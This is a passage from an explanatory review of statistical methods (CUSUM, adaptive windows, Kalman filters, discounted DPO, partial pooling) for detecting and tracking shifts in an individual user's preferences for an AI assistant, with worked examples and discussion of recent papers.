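Mood affects one person's profile more than a population average. With 10,000 independent comparisons and a true rate of 50%, chance alone moves the observed rate by about half a percentage point (one standard error). With ten comparisons from one person, chance moves it by about 16 points, and a single bad mood can affect all ten. These fluctuations mostly cancel when data from many people are pooled, unless something affects everyone at once, such as exam season.

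Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that aligning a system with one person by matching her preferences assumes those preferences are static and don't depend on context. Once they change, or conflict across contexts, it is unclear what the system should match. In a population-level system, conflict is visible as disagreement between people, but in a personal profile it is easy to mistake for noise.

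Pooled data remain useful when a system knows nothing about a new user. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that offers help unasked and trained it on the reactions of 1,000 simulated users, each played by a language model with an invented biography. They sorted preferences into five dimensions: when to interrupt, which tasks matter most, how much the assistant may do without asking, how it should phrase things, and how it should adapt to the setting. A small language model first learned from all the simulated users together, then adjusted to each user separately using that user's feedback.

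In the simulation, the pooled stage brought most of the gain. The assistant's decisions to speak or stay silent matched the simulated user's wishes 14% of the time before training and 82% after it. Individual adjustment raised this to about 88%, but the gain in unfamiliar situations was not statistically significant. The results also depend on which model simulates the user. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which played this role, had also helped to generate the training data. When Xuan and colleagues replaced it with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the figure dropped from 88% to 40%.

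The evidence about dimensions and directions comes from only 34 real people, who each compared ten pairs of responses to everyday scenes and explained their choices. They shared broad concerns, such as timing and control, but wanted different things within each. Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning from a population can identify the common dimensions of preference but cannot fully determine each user's direction. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on short comments, and the researchers had defined the five dimensions beforehand, partly from earlier studies. Participants also chose the personalised response in 62% of comparisons, but this is weak evidence of individual fit because the personalisation was based on the simulated users' preferences, not the participants' own.

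Suppose half of all users want an assistant to ask before it buys anything and the other half want it to go ahead. The disagreement shows that this dimension matters, but the average falls in the middle and matches nobody's preference. If the pooled data later shift towards asking first, a developer learns that this dimension is worth watching, but almost nothing about any particular user, who may have wanted to be asked all along or may be moving the other way.

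## Detecting a shift from choices and feedback

A change detector is a rule that compares each new choice with a user's old preference and raises an alarm when the two no longer match. It can raise a false alarm, or detect a real change long after it happens. With a fixed amount of data, reducing false alarms increases the delay, and reducing the delay increases false alarms. Factories faced the same trade-off in the 1920s, when they wanted to notice faults in a process quickly without stopping it unnecessarily. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes the usual approach, which is to set the average number of observations before a false alarm and then minimise the delay in detecting a real change.

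### Asking the same question again

Machine learning researchers call any change in the data that a model learns from "concept drift". *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes virtual drift, in which the inputs change, from real drift, in which the right output for the same input changes. For example, a student whose questions move from coursework to recipes shows virtual drift. A detector that receives only her choices, without the topics of her questions, can't distinguish this from a change in her preferences.

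The most direct way to detect a shift is to show a user the same comparisons again at intervals. Repeats within a short period also measure how often her answers vary when her preferences haven't changed, which gives a baseline for judging later changes. Someone with a fixed 80% chance of choosing the more detailed response will give two different answers to the same question 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If her chance then falls to 40%, an old answer and a new one will differ 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). So if a third of her answers differ between March and June, but a third also differed within March, that is no sign of drift. The baseline has to come from the same questions, because people are less consistent on hard ones.

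*SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a method for keeping a personalised language model up to date. To measure how real writing histories change, Kim and Kim divided each person's Amazon reviews into five consecutive periods. They compared the change from the first period to the last with a noise floor, the random variation within the same person's reviews. The mix of star ratings changed 2.7 times as much as the noise floor, and the content of the reviews changed 4.1 times as much. Some of this is virtual drift, because people review different products over the years, and Kim and Kim do not claim that every difference reflects a changed preference.

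### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence that a change has occurred. For the assistant user, the old rate of choosing detail is 80% and the suspected new rate is 40%. Each choice adds the logarithm of how much more probable it is under the new rate than under the old one:

choice of the short answer: ln(0.6 / 0.2) = ln 3 = +1.10

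choice of the detailed answer: ln(0.4 / 0.8) = −0.69

If the total would fall below zero, the test resets it to zero:

new total = max(0, old total + evidence from this choice)

Suppose she picks short, detailed, short and short. The total starts at zero and goes to 1.10, 0.41, 1.50 and then 2.60. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold the developer set in advance, such as 5.

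While she still chooses detail 80% of the time, the evidence averages 0.2 × 1.10 − 0.8 × 0.69, or −0.33 per comparison, and the total stays near zero. After the change, it averages 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69, or +0.38, so the total takes about 5 / 0.38, or 13 comparisons, to reach the threshold, which is over six weeks at two comparisons a week. Without the floor at zero, 100 comparisons under the old preference would leave the total at about −33, and it would take nearly 90 new ones to return to zero.

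Halme and Koivunen show that if nothing changes, a threshold of b leads to an average wait of at least e^b comparisons before the first false alarm. The true average is often much longer, and developers can estimate it by simulation.

| Threshold | Average wait for a false alarm, at least | Approximate delay after the change | Delay at two a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 comparisons | 8 comparisons | 4 weeks |
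| 5 | 148 comparisons | 13 comparisons | 6.5 weeks |
| 7 | 1,097 comparisons | 18 comparisons | 9 weeks |

Raising the threshold by one point multiplies the guaranteed wait before a false alarm by 2.7 but delays detection by only two or three comparisons. If the analyst knows both rates and the choices are independent, no other test with the same average wait before a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay. In the running example, the ten recent comparisons, including six choices of the short answer, add up to about 3.8, so a threshold of 5 would not yet produce an alarm unless the short choices came close together.

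Small shifts take far longer to detect. For a fall from 80% to 70%, even a test designed for exactly that change gains only 0.028 per comparison. By the same approximation, it would need about 177 comparisons, or 20 months.

A test designed for the wrong change does even worse. If the developer expects a fall to 40% but the user settles at 70%, her choices fit the old preference better than the expected new one, so the total falls on average. This happens at any new rate above about 61%, and the test then raises an alarm only if she happens to choose a run of short answers.

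### Adaptive windows

Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) does not require guessing the new rate. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) proposed it so that programmers would not have to choose a time scale for change in advance. The algorithm keeps a window of recent results and checks the ways to split it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance plausibly allows, it drops old results. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a shift.

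In the basic version, with n₀ older results and n₁ newer ones, the algorithm makes a cut when the averages differ by more than

√( ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n / δ) )

where n is the total and δ limits the chance of a false cut at any one step. For the user's ten early and ten recent comparisons, with δ at 5%, the averages would have to differ by 0.86. They differ by 0.40, so the window stays whole. A gap of 0.40 would be enough only with about 57 comparisons on each side, which means more than six months of new data at two a week, against six and a half weeks for CUSUM. The two figures rest on different guarantees about false alarms, so they aren't a strict race, but they indicate what it costs to assume so little.

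A fixed window is simpler, but choosing its length means guessing how preferences will change. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), small windows suit sudden changes but can miss gradual ones, while large windows can be more accurate but may miss rapid changes.

### Ten thousand comparisons a day

A population-level system has much more data. Suppose a company receives 10,000 comparisons a day and about half favour the detailed answer. The standard error is then about half a point for one day's rate and 0.71 points for the difference between two days. A one-point shift between two days is 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone produces a difference at least that large in about one pair of days in six. Between two whole weeks, the same shift is 3.7 standard errors, and chance alone produces a difference at least that large in about one pair of weeks in 5,000. Comparing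 whole weeks also prevents differences between weekdays and weekends from being mistaken for drift.

CUSUM gives similar results. A threshold of 15.1 guarantees an average of at least a year's data, or 3.65 million comparisons, before a false alarm. The test would still detect a fall from 50% to 49% after about 75,000 comparisons, which take just over a week to collect. The individual user's fall from 80% to 70% is ten times as large but takes 20 months to detect.

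Yet the alarm shows only that the average has moved. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes it more certain that the average fell, but doesn't show whether people changed their minds or the mix of users and questions changed.

These calculations also assume that the comparisons are independent, and repeated raters break that assumption. Suppose the 70,000 comparisons in a week come from 500 people who make 140 each, and that people's personal rates of choosing detail vary with a standard deviation of 22 points. Two comparisons by the same person then have a correlation of about 0.2, and the variance of the weekly average is larger by a factor of

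1 + (140 − 1) × 0.2 = 28.8

The 70,000 comparisons give as much information about the average as roughly 2,400 independent ones. If a different 500 people answer the next week, a one-point shift is only 0.7 standard errors. If the same people answer in both weeks, lasting differences between them cancel when the analyst compares each person's answers across the two weeks, so a fixed panel can be more sensitive than a larger, changing sample.

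One person's choices can also be dependent. Five choices of the short option in a row bring the CUSUM total to 5.5, past the threshold. If the choices were independent, someone who still prefers detail would produce such a run about once in 3,000 tries, but a single hurried session could easily produce one. A developer can guard against this by requiring evidence from several sessions before accepting an alarm.

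### Gradual, sudden and recurring change

So far the user's preference has changed overnight. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) illustrates other shapes with a newsreader called Kate. Her interest in meat prices in New Zealand begins abruptly when she has to write an article about them, which is a sudden drift. Her interest in property news grows over time as she becomes keener to buy a flat, which is a gradual one. In a recurring drift, an old interest comes back after an absence. (The term covers more than preference drift does, since Kate's interest in meat prices may end with the assignment.)

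Gradual drift is hard to detect early because the first few unusual choices look like noise. Suppose the assistant user's rate of choosing detail falls by one point per comparison, from 80% to 40% over 20 weeks. For roughly the first 19 comparisons, the CUSUM evidence is negative on average. The total then rises, slowly at first, and reaches 5 after roughly 40 comparisons, when the change is complete. *PREFER* (2026), a system for summarising reviews, also lagged behind the true preference in simulations where that preference shifted gradually between two aspects of a product. It lagged because it received feedback only after each interaction.

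Recurring changes are harder to handle with alarms. A student who wants detailed answers in term time and short ones in the holidays would set off an alarm after each switch. With a delay of six and a half weeks, a system that updated her profile at every alarm would adapt to the summer holiday about halfway through and to the new term after much of it had passed. Once the pattern is clear, it works better to keep separate entries for term time and holidays, as it does for different subjects.

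### Many users and many traits

A developer who monitors 10,000 users, each making two comparisons a week, receives 20,000 comparisons a week. With a threshold of 5, these could produce as many as 135 false alarms every week. If ten users' preferences change that week, most of the alarms may be false, even though each user's test meets its guarantee.

Raising the threshold to 9.9 limits false alarms to about one a week across all users, but detecting a real change in a user then takes 26 comparisons, or 13 weeks. Monitoring five traits for each user, such as length, tone and formality, would require a threshold of 11.5 and increase the delay to about 15 weeks. The delay grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, so five times as many tests add only about two weeks.

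A limit on the average wait doesn't control the share of alarms that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows why with a simple case in which nobody changes and the developer acts on the first alarm. Every user in that first report is a false detection, even if the alarm took 10,000 observations. The paper proposes limiting the expected share of false detections relative to the expected length of monitoring. With a limit of 0.001 per step, a developer who expects to monitor for 50 steps can keep that share at or below 5%. In one of the paper's procedures, strong evidence about several users lowers the evidence required for the others, which helps most when many people change together.

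### Signals beyond choices

Two comparisons a week may be optimistic, since *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback. Despite its name, *DRIFT* describes a method for training on users' complaints, not for detecting drift. Conversations contain more evidence. In a dataset of 88,920 conversations, labels produced with GPT-4 marked about 12% as containing dissatisfaction and 5% as containing satisfaction. A correction such as "shorter, please" also identifies what the user wants changed, which a thumbs-down does not. But corrections are noisy too, and they can become more frequent because the questions got harder or the chatbot got worse.

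People sometimes announce a change outright. In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) consider an assistant that has recorded a preference for detailed explanations and then reads that the user wants short summaries. The user may have changed her mind, or she may want brevity only in some meetings. The remark may also be sarcasm after a long answer, or come from a document that someone else wrote. They tested several kinds of memory on simulated conversations containing real changes and misleading remarks. A memory that favoured recent statements adopted 86% of the real changes, but it also recorded a false change in 41% of the cases that involved sarcasm, typos or weak evidence. One that relied on a fixed summary adopted 63% of the real changes and recorded a false change in 25% of those cases. For their own system, the figures were 84% and 9%, respectively. They had trained it on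 conversations from the same generator, though with different users and topics, which probably raised its scores.

Their method also asks the user when the evidence is unclear, up to about once in twelve interactions. They prove that asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking plus the answer's error rate is lower than the error rate of the best decision without asking. After a real change, a yes-or-no answer that is right 90% of the time adds 1.76 on average to the CUSUM statistic, about as much as four or five comparisons. The value of asking depends on people knowing their own preferences, and some describe them poorly.

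A life event can justify an earlier alarm, even though it isn't evidence of any particular change. The Bayesian version of change detection, which Halme and Koivunen also review, starts from a prior probability of change and updates it with each choice. Suppose the prior is normally 1%, and a user picks three short answers in a row. If each choice triples the odds of a change, the probability rises to 21%. If she has just started a new job and the prior is 20%, the same three choices raise it to 87%. The reliability of the result depends on how accurate the prior is, and an assistant would first have to learn of the event and work out which preferences it might affect.

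### Detection in language-model feedback

Published work that applies tests such as CUSUM or ADWIN to language-model preference feedback is hard to find. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM with a language model, but to detect when the model's uncertainty drops as it reasons. Most related systems adjust their estimates continuously without testing for a change. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025), for example, combines an average over recent conversation turns, which tracks quick changes, with a slower moving average, which tracks long-term trends.

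Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, come closer to a detector for each user. Their system chooses among responses from several language models, predicts the user's rating, and keeps a moving average of its errors:

new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

When the average rises, the system tries responses whose appeal to the user is less certain. A user can't approve of a short answer she never sees, so a system that always shows the response it ranks highest may collect no evidence that her taste has changed. In a test based on ratings from 1,500 people, with simulated changes of preference, the method beat a system that always picked its highest-ranked response by 4.0 points. The two did about equally well when preferences stayed the same.

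Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that the average reaches at least half of the new error level after one interaction. It responds this quickly because the latest error has a 70% weight, so one careless rating moves it just as fast. A related rule, which restores uncertainty after a surprising error, fires in about 40% of interactions. Firing that often may be harmless if the system only experiments a little more in response, but it would make the rule useless as an alarm that prompts a developer to rewrite someone's profile.

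*SPRInG* has a similar limitation. Kim and Kim give a high drift score to writing that the user's personalised model predicts poorly compared with the general model, as long as the text is plausible under the general model. The system then selects a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring items in each period without testing whether a change occurred, so it will select some "drift" even from a user who has not changed.

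The timing of changes in most experiments is also artificial. *ARF-RLHF* (2025) switches to a different dataset every 500 training steps. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) assumes fixed preferences in its main experiments, but gives every simulated user new ones at round 250 in a stress test. Because researchers know when the change occurs, they can easily measure how long it takes to detect. Measuring how often a detector mistakes ordinary wavering for drift would require repeated answers from real people while their preferences held steady.

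## Updating a preference model without forgetting too much

When a user's choices have shifted, a system must decide how much weight to give older feedback. Keeping all of it makthe profile slow to reflect the change, but dropping too much leaves the profile based on so few answers that careless ones can distort it. Most systems weight feedback by its age without testing whether the user's choices have changed.

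### Windows and discounts

A sliding window keeps the latest comparisons, up to a fixed number, and ignores the rest. Exponential discounting keeps them all, but multiplies every weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, each time a new comparison arrives. A comparison with j newer ones after it then has weight γ^j, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives the weighted share of detailed choices:

estimated rate = Σ γ^j · y / Σ γ^j

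where y is 1 for a detailed answer and 0 for a short one. The assistant user chose detail in 8 of her first 10 comparisons and 4 of her last 10. With choices spread evenly within each block, her estimated liking for detail is 60% with no discount, 50% with a factor of 0.9 and 44% with a factor of 0.8.

Unequal weights also make the estimate noisier. The effective sample size, (Σ weights)² / Σ (weights²), is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision. The table's last two columns give the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points. The first of these is for the case where her true rate fell from 80% to 40% halfway through, and the second is for the case where it stayed at 80%.

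| Rule | Estimate | Effective sample | Error if she changed | Error if she did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 60% | 20 | 22 | 9 |
| Factor 0.9 | 50% | 15 | 16 | 10 |
| Factor 0.8 | 44% | 9 | 17 | 13 |
| Last 10 only | 40% | 10 | 15 | 13 |

A factor of 0.9 is worth using here because it removes six points of error after a change and adds only about one point otherwise. The factor of 0.8 comes closer to her new rate on average but is no more accurate, because noise cancels the gain. The window of ten does best after the change only because it happens to start where the change did; a window of 15 would give 53%.

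Discounted estimates also lag behind gradual drift. The weighted average age of the data in a long-running estimate is γ / (1 − γ) comparisons, which is nine for a discount factor of 0.9 and four for 0.8. If her liking for detail falls by one point per comparison, the two estimates will be about nine and four points too high, respectively.

Whether the discount applies per comparison or per week also matters. If she makes 20 comparisons in one afternoon, a per-comparison factor of 0.9 cuts the weight of her earlier comparisons to 12% of what it was, even though her tastes have had no time to change. A weekly discount avoids this.

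Favouring recent data helps more when preferences drift quickly relative to the noise in observations. *LATTE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain average with using only the latest observation when a preference moves in a straight line. By its formulas, with 20 past sessions and a single trait, the plain average is more accurate unless the preference moves by more than about 9% of the noise's standard deviation per session.

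They also tested several rules on dated Amazon reviews. A language model had to write a user's next review from a numerical profile of her earlier ones, and the score measured how far its wording overlapped with what she really wrote. A plain average of her past reviews scored 0.219, an average of the last eight 0.223, and a time-decayed average 0.231. The researchers then described each review by how it differed from similar users' reviews of the same product. With these profiles, the plain average scored 0.240, and giving the newest review extra weight lowered the score to 0.235. A small neural network that had learned from many users' histories how to predict the next state reached 0.259. So the order of the reviews carried useful information, but a hand-set preference for the newest one did not always extract it. (Overlap in wording is an indirect measure of preference, and only about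 a fifth to a quarter of the Amazon users had enough reviews and peers to be included.)

### Resetting after an alarm

A system with a change detector can keep all its data until an alarm, then discard the old data. If it discards everything from before the alarm, it has nothing left to estimate from. With the cumulative-sum test, the best estimate of when the change began is the last time the running total was zero, so the system can keep the comparisons made since then, about 13 in the running example.

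If she picks the short option five times in one hurried session and this sets off a false alarm, the system would discard months of earlier choices and keep only those five. Her estimated liking for detail would then be 0%, and the Bradley-Terry score gap would be minus infinity. A small change, such as a fall from 80% to 70%, takes about 20 months to set off an alarm, and until then the old data keep their full weight.

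A gentler reset keeps the old estimate but increases its uncertainty, so the next few answers change it more. This requires a model that stores uncertainty along with its estimates.

### Preference as a hidden, moving quantity

In a state-space model, the preference is a hidden quantity that moves over time, and each answer is a noisy reading of it. The simplest version is a random walk:

preference now = previous preference + random step (variance q)

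answer = preference now + noise (variance r)

The standard way to estimate such a quantity is the Kalman filter, published in 1960. As *SpecKCast* (2026) explains, the filter is exact when the movement is linear and both the steps and the noise follow a normal distribution. It alternates between two operations. Let P be the variance of the estimate after the last answer. Before the next answer, the preference may have moved, so the variance grows to M = P + q. When the answer arrives, the estimate moves part of the way towards it:

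new estimate = old estimate + K · (answer − old estimate)

K = M / (M + r)

K is the Kalman gain, the weight of the new answer. The answer also reduces the variance to (1 − K) · M.

After enough regular answers, the growth and the reduction balance. Then M = (1 − K) · M + q, which means that K · M = q. The definition of K also gives M = r · K / (1 − K), and putting the two together yields

K² / (1 − K) = q / r

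If the drift variance is 1% of the noise variance, K is 0.095, so each new choice gets about 10% of the weight. If the variances are equal, K is 0.62. Suppose the estimate of the user's liking for detail is 60% and she picks a short answer. The estimate falls to 54% in the first case and to 23% in the second.

With a constant gain K, the filter is the same as exponential discounting with γ = 1 − K, so any discount factor implies an assumption about how fast people change. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to a drift variance of about 1.1% of the noise variance. For choices near 50%, the noise variance is about 0.25, so at two comparisons a week the probability of choosing an option would typically drift by 16 percentage points a month. That seems like a lot for someone with settled tastes, though perhaps not for a new user.

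The filter's gain adapts to the situation, unlike a fixed discount. If there is no drift and the starting estimate is vague, the nth answer gets a weight of 1/n and the result is the plain average. The gain also adjusts for irregular gaps between answers. If a user who normally makes 50 comparisons in 25 weeks stays away for that long, her first answer back gets a weight of about 37% instead of 10%. The parameters can also differ between people. *Anchored Variational Inference for Personalized Sequential Latent-State Models* (2026) describes filters whose rules for carrying the hidden state forward vary from person to person, which would suit the finding that younger adults' values are less stable.

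The weak point is the ratio q / r. A developer who mistakes wavering for drift sets it too high, and the profile changes in response to noise. Repeating questions within a short period helps to measure r separately. The filter also treats each answer's noise as independent, although a bad mood can affect a whole session. It is only an approximation for choices between two answers, because these do not follow a normal distribution. A random walk can also move without limit, while the Dutch panel suggests that people's values change only within bounds.

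### Discounted training for a shared language model

A small profile is easy to refit after every answer. For a whole language model, discounting has to happen during training. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a way to do this called Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization (NS-DPO), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than a fixed reference model does:

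s(A) = τ · ln( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) + constant

Here π(A) and π_ref(A) are the probabilities of response A under the trained and reference models, and τ controls how close the trained model stays to the reference. The constant cancels when we compare two responses.

Son and colleagues assume a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which the scores may differ at each date t:

P(A over B at time t) = σ( s(A, t) − s(B, t) )

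They do not estimate a separate set of scores for every date. They estimate only the scores for the present, T, and give older comparisons less weight in the training loss:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · ln σ( s(A, T) − s(B, T) )

where A is the response the rater preferred. With γ = 1, this is ordinary DPO. With 100 equal time steps and γ = 0.95, the most recent 20 steps hold 20% of the data but get about 65% of the weight.

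#### The bound on drift and the regret result

The theory does not specify how preferences move. It assumes only that the total movement of the true parameters, added up over all time steps, stays within a budget B. One large jump can use up the same budget as a hundred small steps. The result concerns regret, which here means the difference in expected reward, judged by present preferences, between the best available model and the trained one. Part of the regret comes from having limited data (learning error) and part from the movement of preferences since people gave the feedback (tracking error). Stronger discounting reduces the tracking error but leaves less data to learn from. Son and colleagues balance the two with

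γ = 1 − √( B / (d · T) )

where d is the number of features that determine a response's score. With n comparisons, regret is then at most of the order of

d · √B · n^(−1/4)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data. Standard methods for fixed preferences have a bound that shrinks with n^(−1/2), so they need only four times as much. If the drift budget quadruples, the NS-DPO bound doubles.

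In the paper's synthetic test, which has eight features, the parameters move a total distance B of about 3.1 over 100 steps, so the formula recommends a factor of about 0.94. The theorem treats B as known, but with real feedback nobody knows it in advance. The proof also requires some data from every time step, and it covers models whose scores are a linear function of fixed features, not the fine-tuning of a whole network.

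#### The experiments

The synthetic test had 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. Preferences stayed fixed for the first third, rotated gradually during the second and stayed fixed again for the last. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of new comparisons correctly with any discount factor between 0.5 and 0.97, while ordinary DPO did clearly worse. A sliding window eventually did about as well as NS-DPO but needed more training steps. It worked best when it covered 33 time steps, about the length of the final stable period, because longer windows included conflicting older data. With real feedback, a developer would have to guess how long preferences had been stable.

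The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2, a Meta language model with seven billion parameters, on three kinds of simulated drift.

| Data | Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on global issues (10,000 comparisons) | Answers moved gradually from US opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion | NS-DPO above 60% accuracy, ordinary methods around 55% |
| UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot prompts and responses (10,000 comparisons) | One reward model supplied the labels before step 51, 66 or 81, and another did so afterwards | NS-DPO stayed above 50% even when every label reversed |
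| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (15,000 comparisons) | Labels moved from helpfulness to safety, suddenly or gradually | NS-DPO ahead by more than 10 points under gradual change |

After sudden changes, the lead was up to 20 points when the change came late and affected most labels. Ordinary DPO weights all training examples equally, so if the change comes at step 81, four fifths of the data carry the old labels and the model learns those. Adding the time step to the prompt so that the model could infer the trend did not help much on the survey data.

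On UltraFeedback without drift, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO, and Son and colleagues conclude that using it does no harm when drift is uncertain. This is more likely to hold for large datasets. With a discount factor of 0.95 over 100 steps, 10,000 comparisons have an effective size of about 3,900, which is still plenty, but a single user's 100 comparisons would have an effective size of about 39.

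For the sudden changes in the Helpful and Harmless data, the researchers also set the discount factor using the true date of the change, which a developer working with real data would not know. All of the drift was artificial. Switching between two reward models, or from American opinions to German ones, creates a known shift for testing the method, but it doesn't show that real preferences move in that way. The country experiment resembles a composition change more than a change of mind, since it replaces one group's answers with another's, but NS-DPO gives the newest labels the most weight in either case.

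### Forgetting only what has changed

A user usually rates only the answer she receives, so a system's choices determine what it can learn. Researchers study this as a bandit problem, in which the system picks one option each round and observes only that option's reward. Regret here is the total reward the system loses over all rounds compared with always picking the best option.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that a model which never updates loses reward at a constant rate after a change. If half of all users reverse their preferences and each wrong answer costs 0.3 points, the loss is 0.15 points per round for as long as the system runs. They quote a rate for a well-tuned sliding window of order √(V · T · log T) over T rounds, where V measures how much preferences vary. With a fixed V, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. (In the bandit literature, this rate applies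 when V counts abrupt changes. If V is the total amount of movement, however it is spread over time, the best achievable rate is of order V^(1/3) · T^(2/3).)

Windows, discounts and resets usually forget everything at the same rate. But a user who switches from preferring short answers to detailed ones may feel the same about formality, and a system that forgets both preferences has to relearn her taste in formality. PEARL, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's method, instead increases the model's uncertainty only about the combination of features in the response whose rating it predicted badly. If s of d features change and the model was about equally certain of all of them, uniform discounting has to add d / s times as much uncertainty for the same effect. With 128 features, about five of which change, that is roughly 25 times as much.

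In a test of PEARL on ratings from 1,500 people, random selection earned an average reward of 0.542 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best sliding window earned 0.560, regular retraining without deliberate experimentation earned 0.601, and PEARL earned 0.641. Periodic restarts came within 0.02 of PEARL.

The comparison puts windows at a disadvantage because the longest one held 1,000 interactions, less than one per user. It also doesn't test selective forgetting within a person very well. The simulation of change inverted all the ratings of half the users, so those users kept none of their old preferences. The gain is therefore better evidence for choosing the right users to forget about than for choosing the right traits to forget. Surprise also mattered little as a trigger. A version that added uncertainty after every response, even when the prediction was right, scored 0.637.

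A system that forgets old feedback also needs some variety in what it shows. In the simulated preference shift from *PREFER*, a version of the review summariser that selected passages partly at random recovered better than one that did not, probably because it kept collecting feedback on aspects it had previously ranked low.

### Borrowing from the population

Every form of forgetting leaves less data about the individual, and a system can fill the gap with data about other people. In partial pooling, a personal estimate is a weighted average of the user's own rate and the population's. With n comparisons from the user, the weights are

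own data: n / (n + k)

population: k / (n + k)

The constant k is the noise variance of one answer divided by the variance of true preferences between people. The more people differ, the smaller k is and the less a system should borrow from the population average. If users prefer the more detailed response 50% of the time on average, and personal rates vary with a standard deviation of 22 points, k is about 4. A user's own data then get a third of the weight after two comparisons and 83% after 20. Borrowing also makes the false alarm described above less severe, since the five hurried choices would give an estimate of 22% instead of 0%.

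The same mechanism also changes the estimates for people whose preferences have stayed the same. Suppose many phone users join and the average preference for detail falls from 50% to 30%, although nobody's preference has shifted. The average makes up half of the estimate for an existing user with four comparisons of her own, so her estimated preference for detail falls by 10 percentage points. For a user with 20 comparisons, it falls by just over three points.

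Discounting makes this dependence permanent. With a factor of 0.9, the weights of all a user's comparisons never add up to more than 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10, and with a factor of 0.8 they never exceed 5. If the population part keeps a fixed weight of 4 and the population average falls by 20 points, the estimate for a user who has given the same answers for years still falls by about six points with a factor of 0.9 and nine with a factor of 0.8. With a calendar discount, the weights of her comparisons also shrink while she is away, so after a long absence the system treats her almost as a new user.

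It is sometimes right to use a shift in the population's average preferences to update the estimate for one user. If exam season makes most students want shorter answers, a system can adapt to a student before she has rated anything. The average can also shift because the mix of users has changed. To keep that effect out of personal estimates, the developer can use only the change within groups of continuing users, or compare each user with people who joined at the same time.

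Profiles that record how a user differs from her peers, as in *LATTE*, have a related weakness. In the model of Li and colleagues, the expected profile equals the user's own state minus a weighted average of her peers' states. If her peers start writing longer reviews and she doesn't, her profile shifts towards brevity, and a forecast may extend that shift even though her own reviews haven't changed.

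### Moods, lasting tastes and seasons

A single discount factor applies to both temporary and lasting changes in a user's choices. Suppose a model estimates a user's preference for detailed answers at 80%, and the user then picks five short answers in one hurried session. A factor of 0.9 per comparison lowers the estimate to 47%. Treating the whole session as one observation with a weight of 10% lowers it only to 72%, but a lasting change then takes several sessions to register.

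Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009), a model of film ratings on Netflix, separated the two speeds. Koren argued that windows and decaying weights lose too much information. He kept all the ratings and split each user's taste into parts:

taste on a given day = lasting baseline + slow trend + deviation for that day

The last part can capture the effect of a mood or of another household member using the account. It doesn't carry over to other days, so one odd evening has little effect on the baseline.

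A state-space model can make the same separation. *An offset–drift Kalman filter for continuous emotion recognition and annotation* (2026) corrects automatic estimates of emotion by splitting their error into a fixed offset and a component that fades, which it calls "drift" (preference drift, by contrast, is lasting). For arousal, the offset accounted for nearly half of the error variance, and the rest faded on a timescale of about 11 seconds. These figures don't apply to preferences, but a preference model can use the same structure, with a slowly moving baseline for lasting taste and a fading component for mood. After one unusual session, a change in taste and a passing mood both fit the data. If the short answers continue over several sessions, the model attributes more of them to the baseline.

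Newer recommenders often learn to distinguish new preferences from long-standing ones by the order of events. *SIFT* (2026), a model that ranks search filters for Airbnb guests, can distinguish a guest who began searching for homes with a crib three days ago from one who has done so steadily for ten months. An average over a fixed period can hide this difference. For most guests, the most-used filter changed between two separate years of data, though the change may reflect a new baby or a larger group of travellers more than a change in taste.

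Rules that weight data only by age handle seasonal preferences poorly, because the most relevant data may be months old. Suppose a student chooses the more detailed answer 80% of the time during term and 40% during a 12-week summer holiday. With two comparisons a week and a decay factor of 0.9 per comparison, her term-time choices carry only 8% of the total weight by the end of the holiday. The estimate is then about 43%, and it takes roughly six weeks of the new term to return to 70%. A factor closer to 1 would produce an average that suits neither season. Resets would discard the term-time data each summer, and a random-walk model would not predict the return of her term-time preferences.

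Separate entries for term and holiday avoid this but create a smaller problem. The term-time entry receives no new choices after the student graduates, so if she enrols on another course years later, the system starts from the preferences it learned during her previous course.

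## How assistants with memory follow one user's changes

Chat assistants often keep preferences as short notes in plain language, such as "prefers detailed answers". Unless developers add a rule to discount older notes, a note has the same influence after a year as after a day. To follow a change, an assistant has to extract preferences from conversation, store them with a date and context, retrieve the relevant ones, mark outdated ones as superseded, and apply the rest. A failure at any of these steps can leave an outdated preference in use.

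### From a remark to a stored note

Suppose a student tells her assistant in March that she likes detailed answers. In September she starts a job and mentions that she now has ten minutes between meetings. The second remark doesn't mention answers, so the assistant may not extract anything from it and may keep following the note from March.

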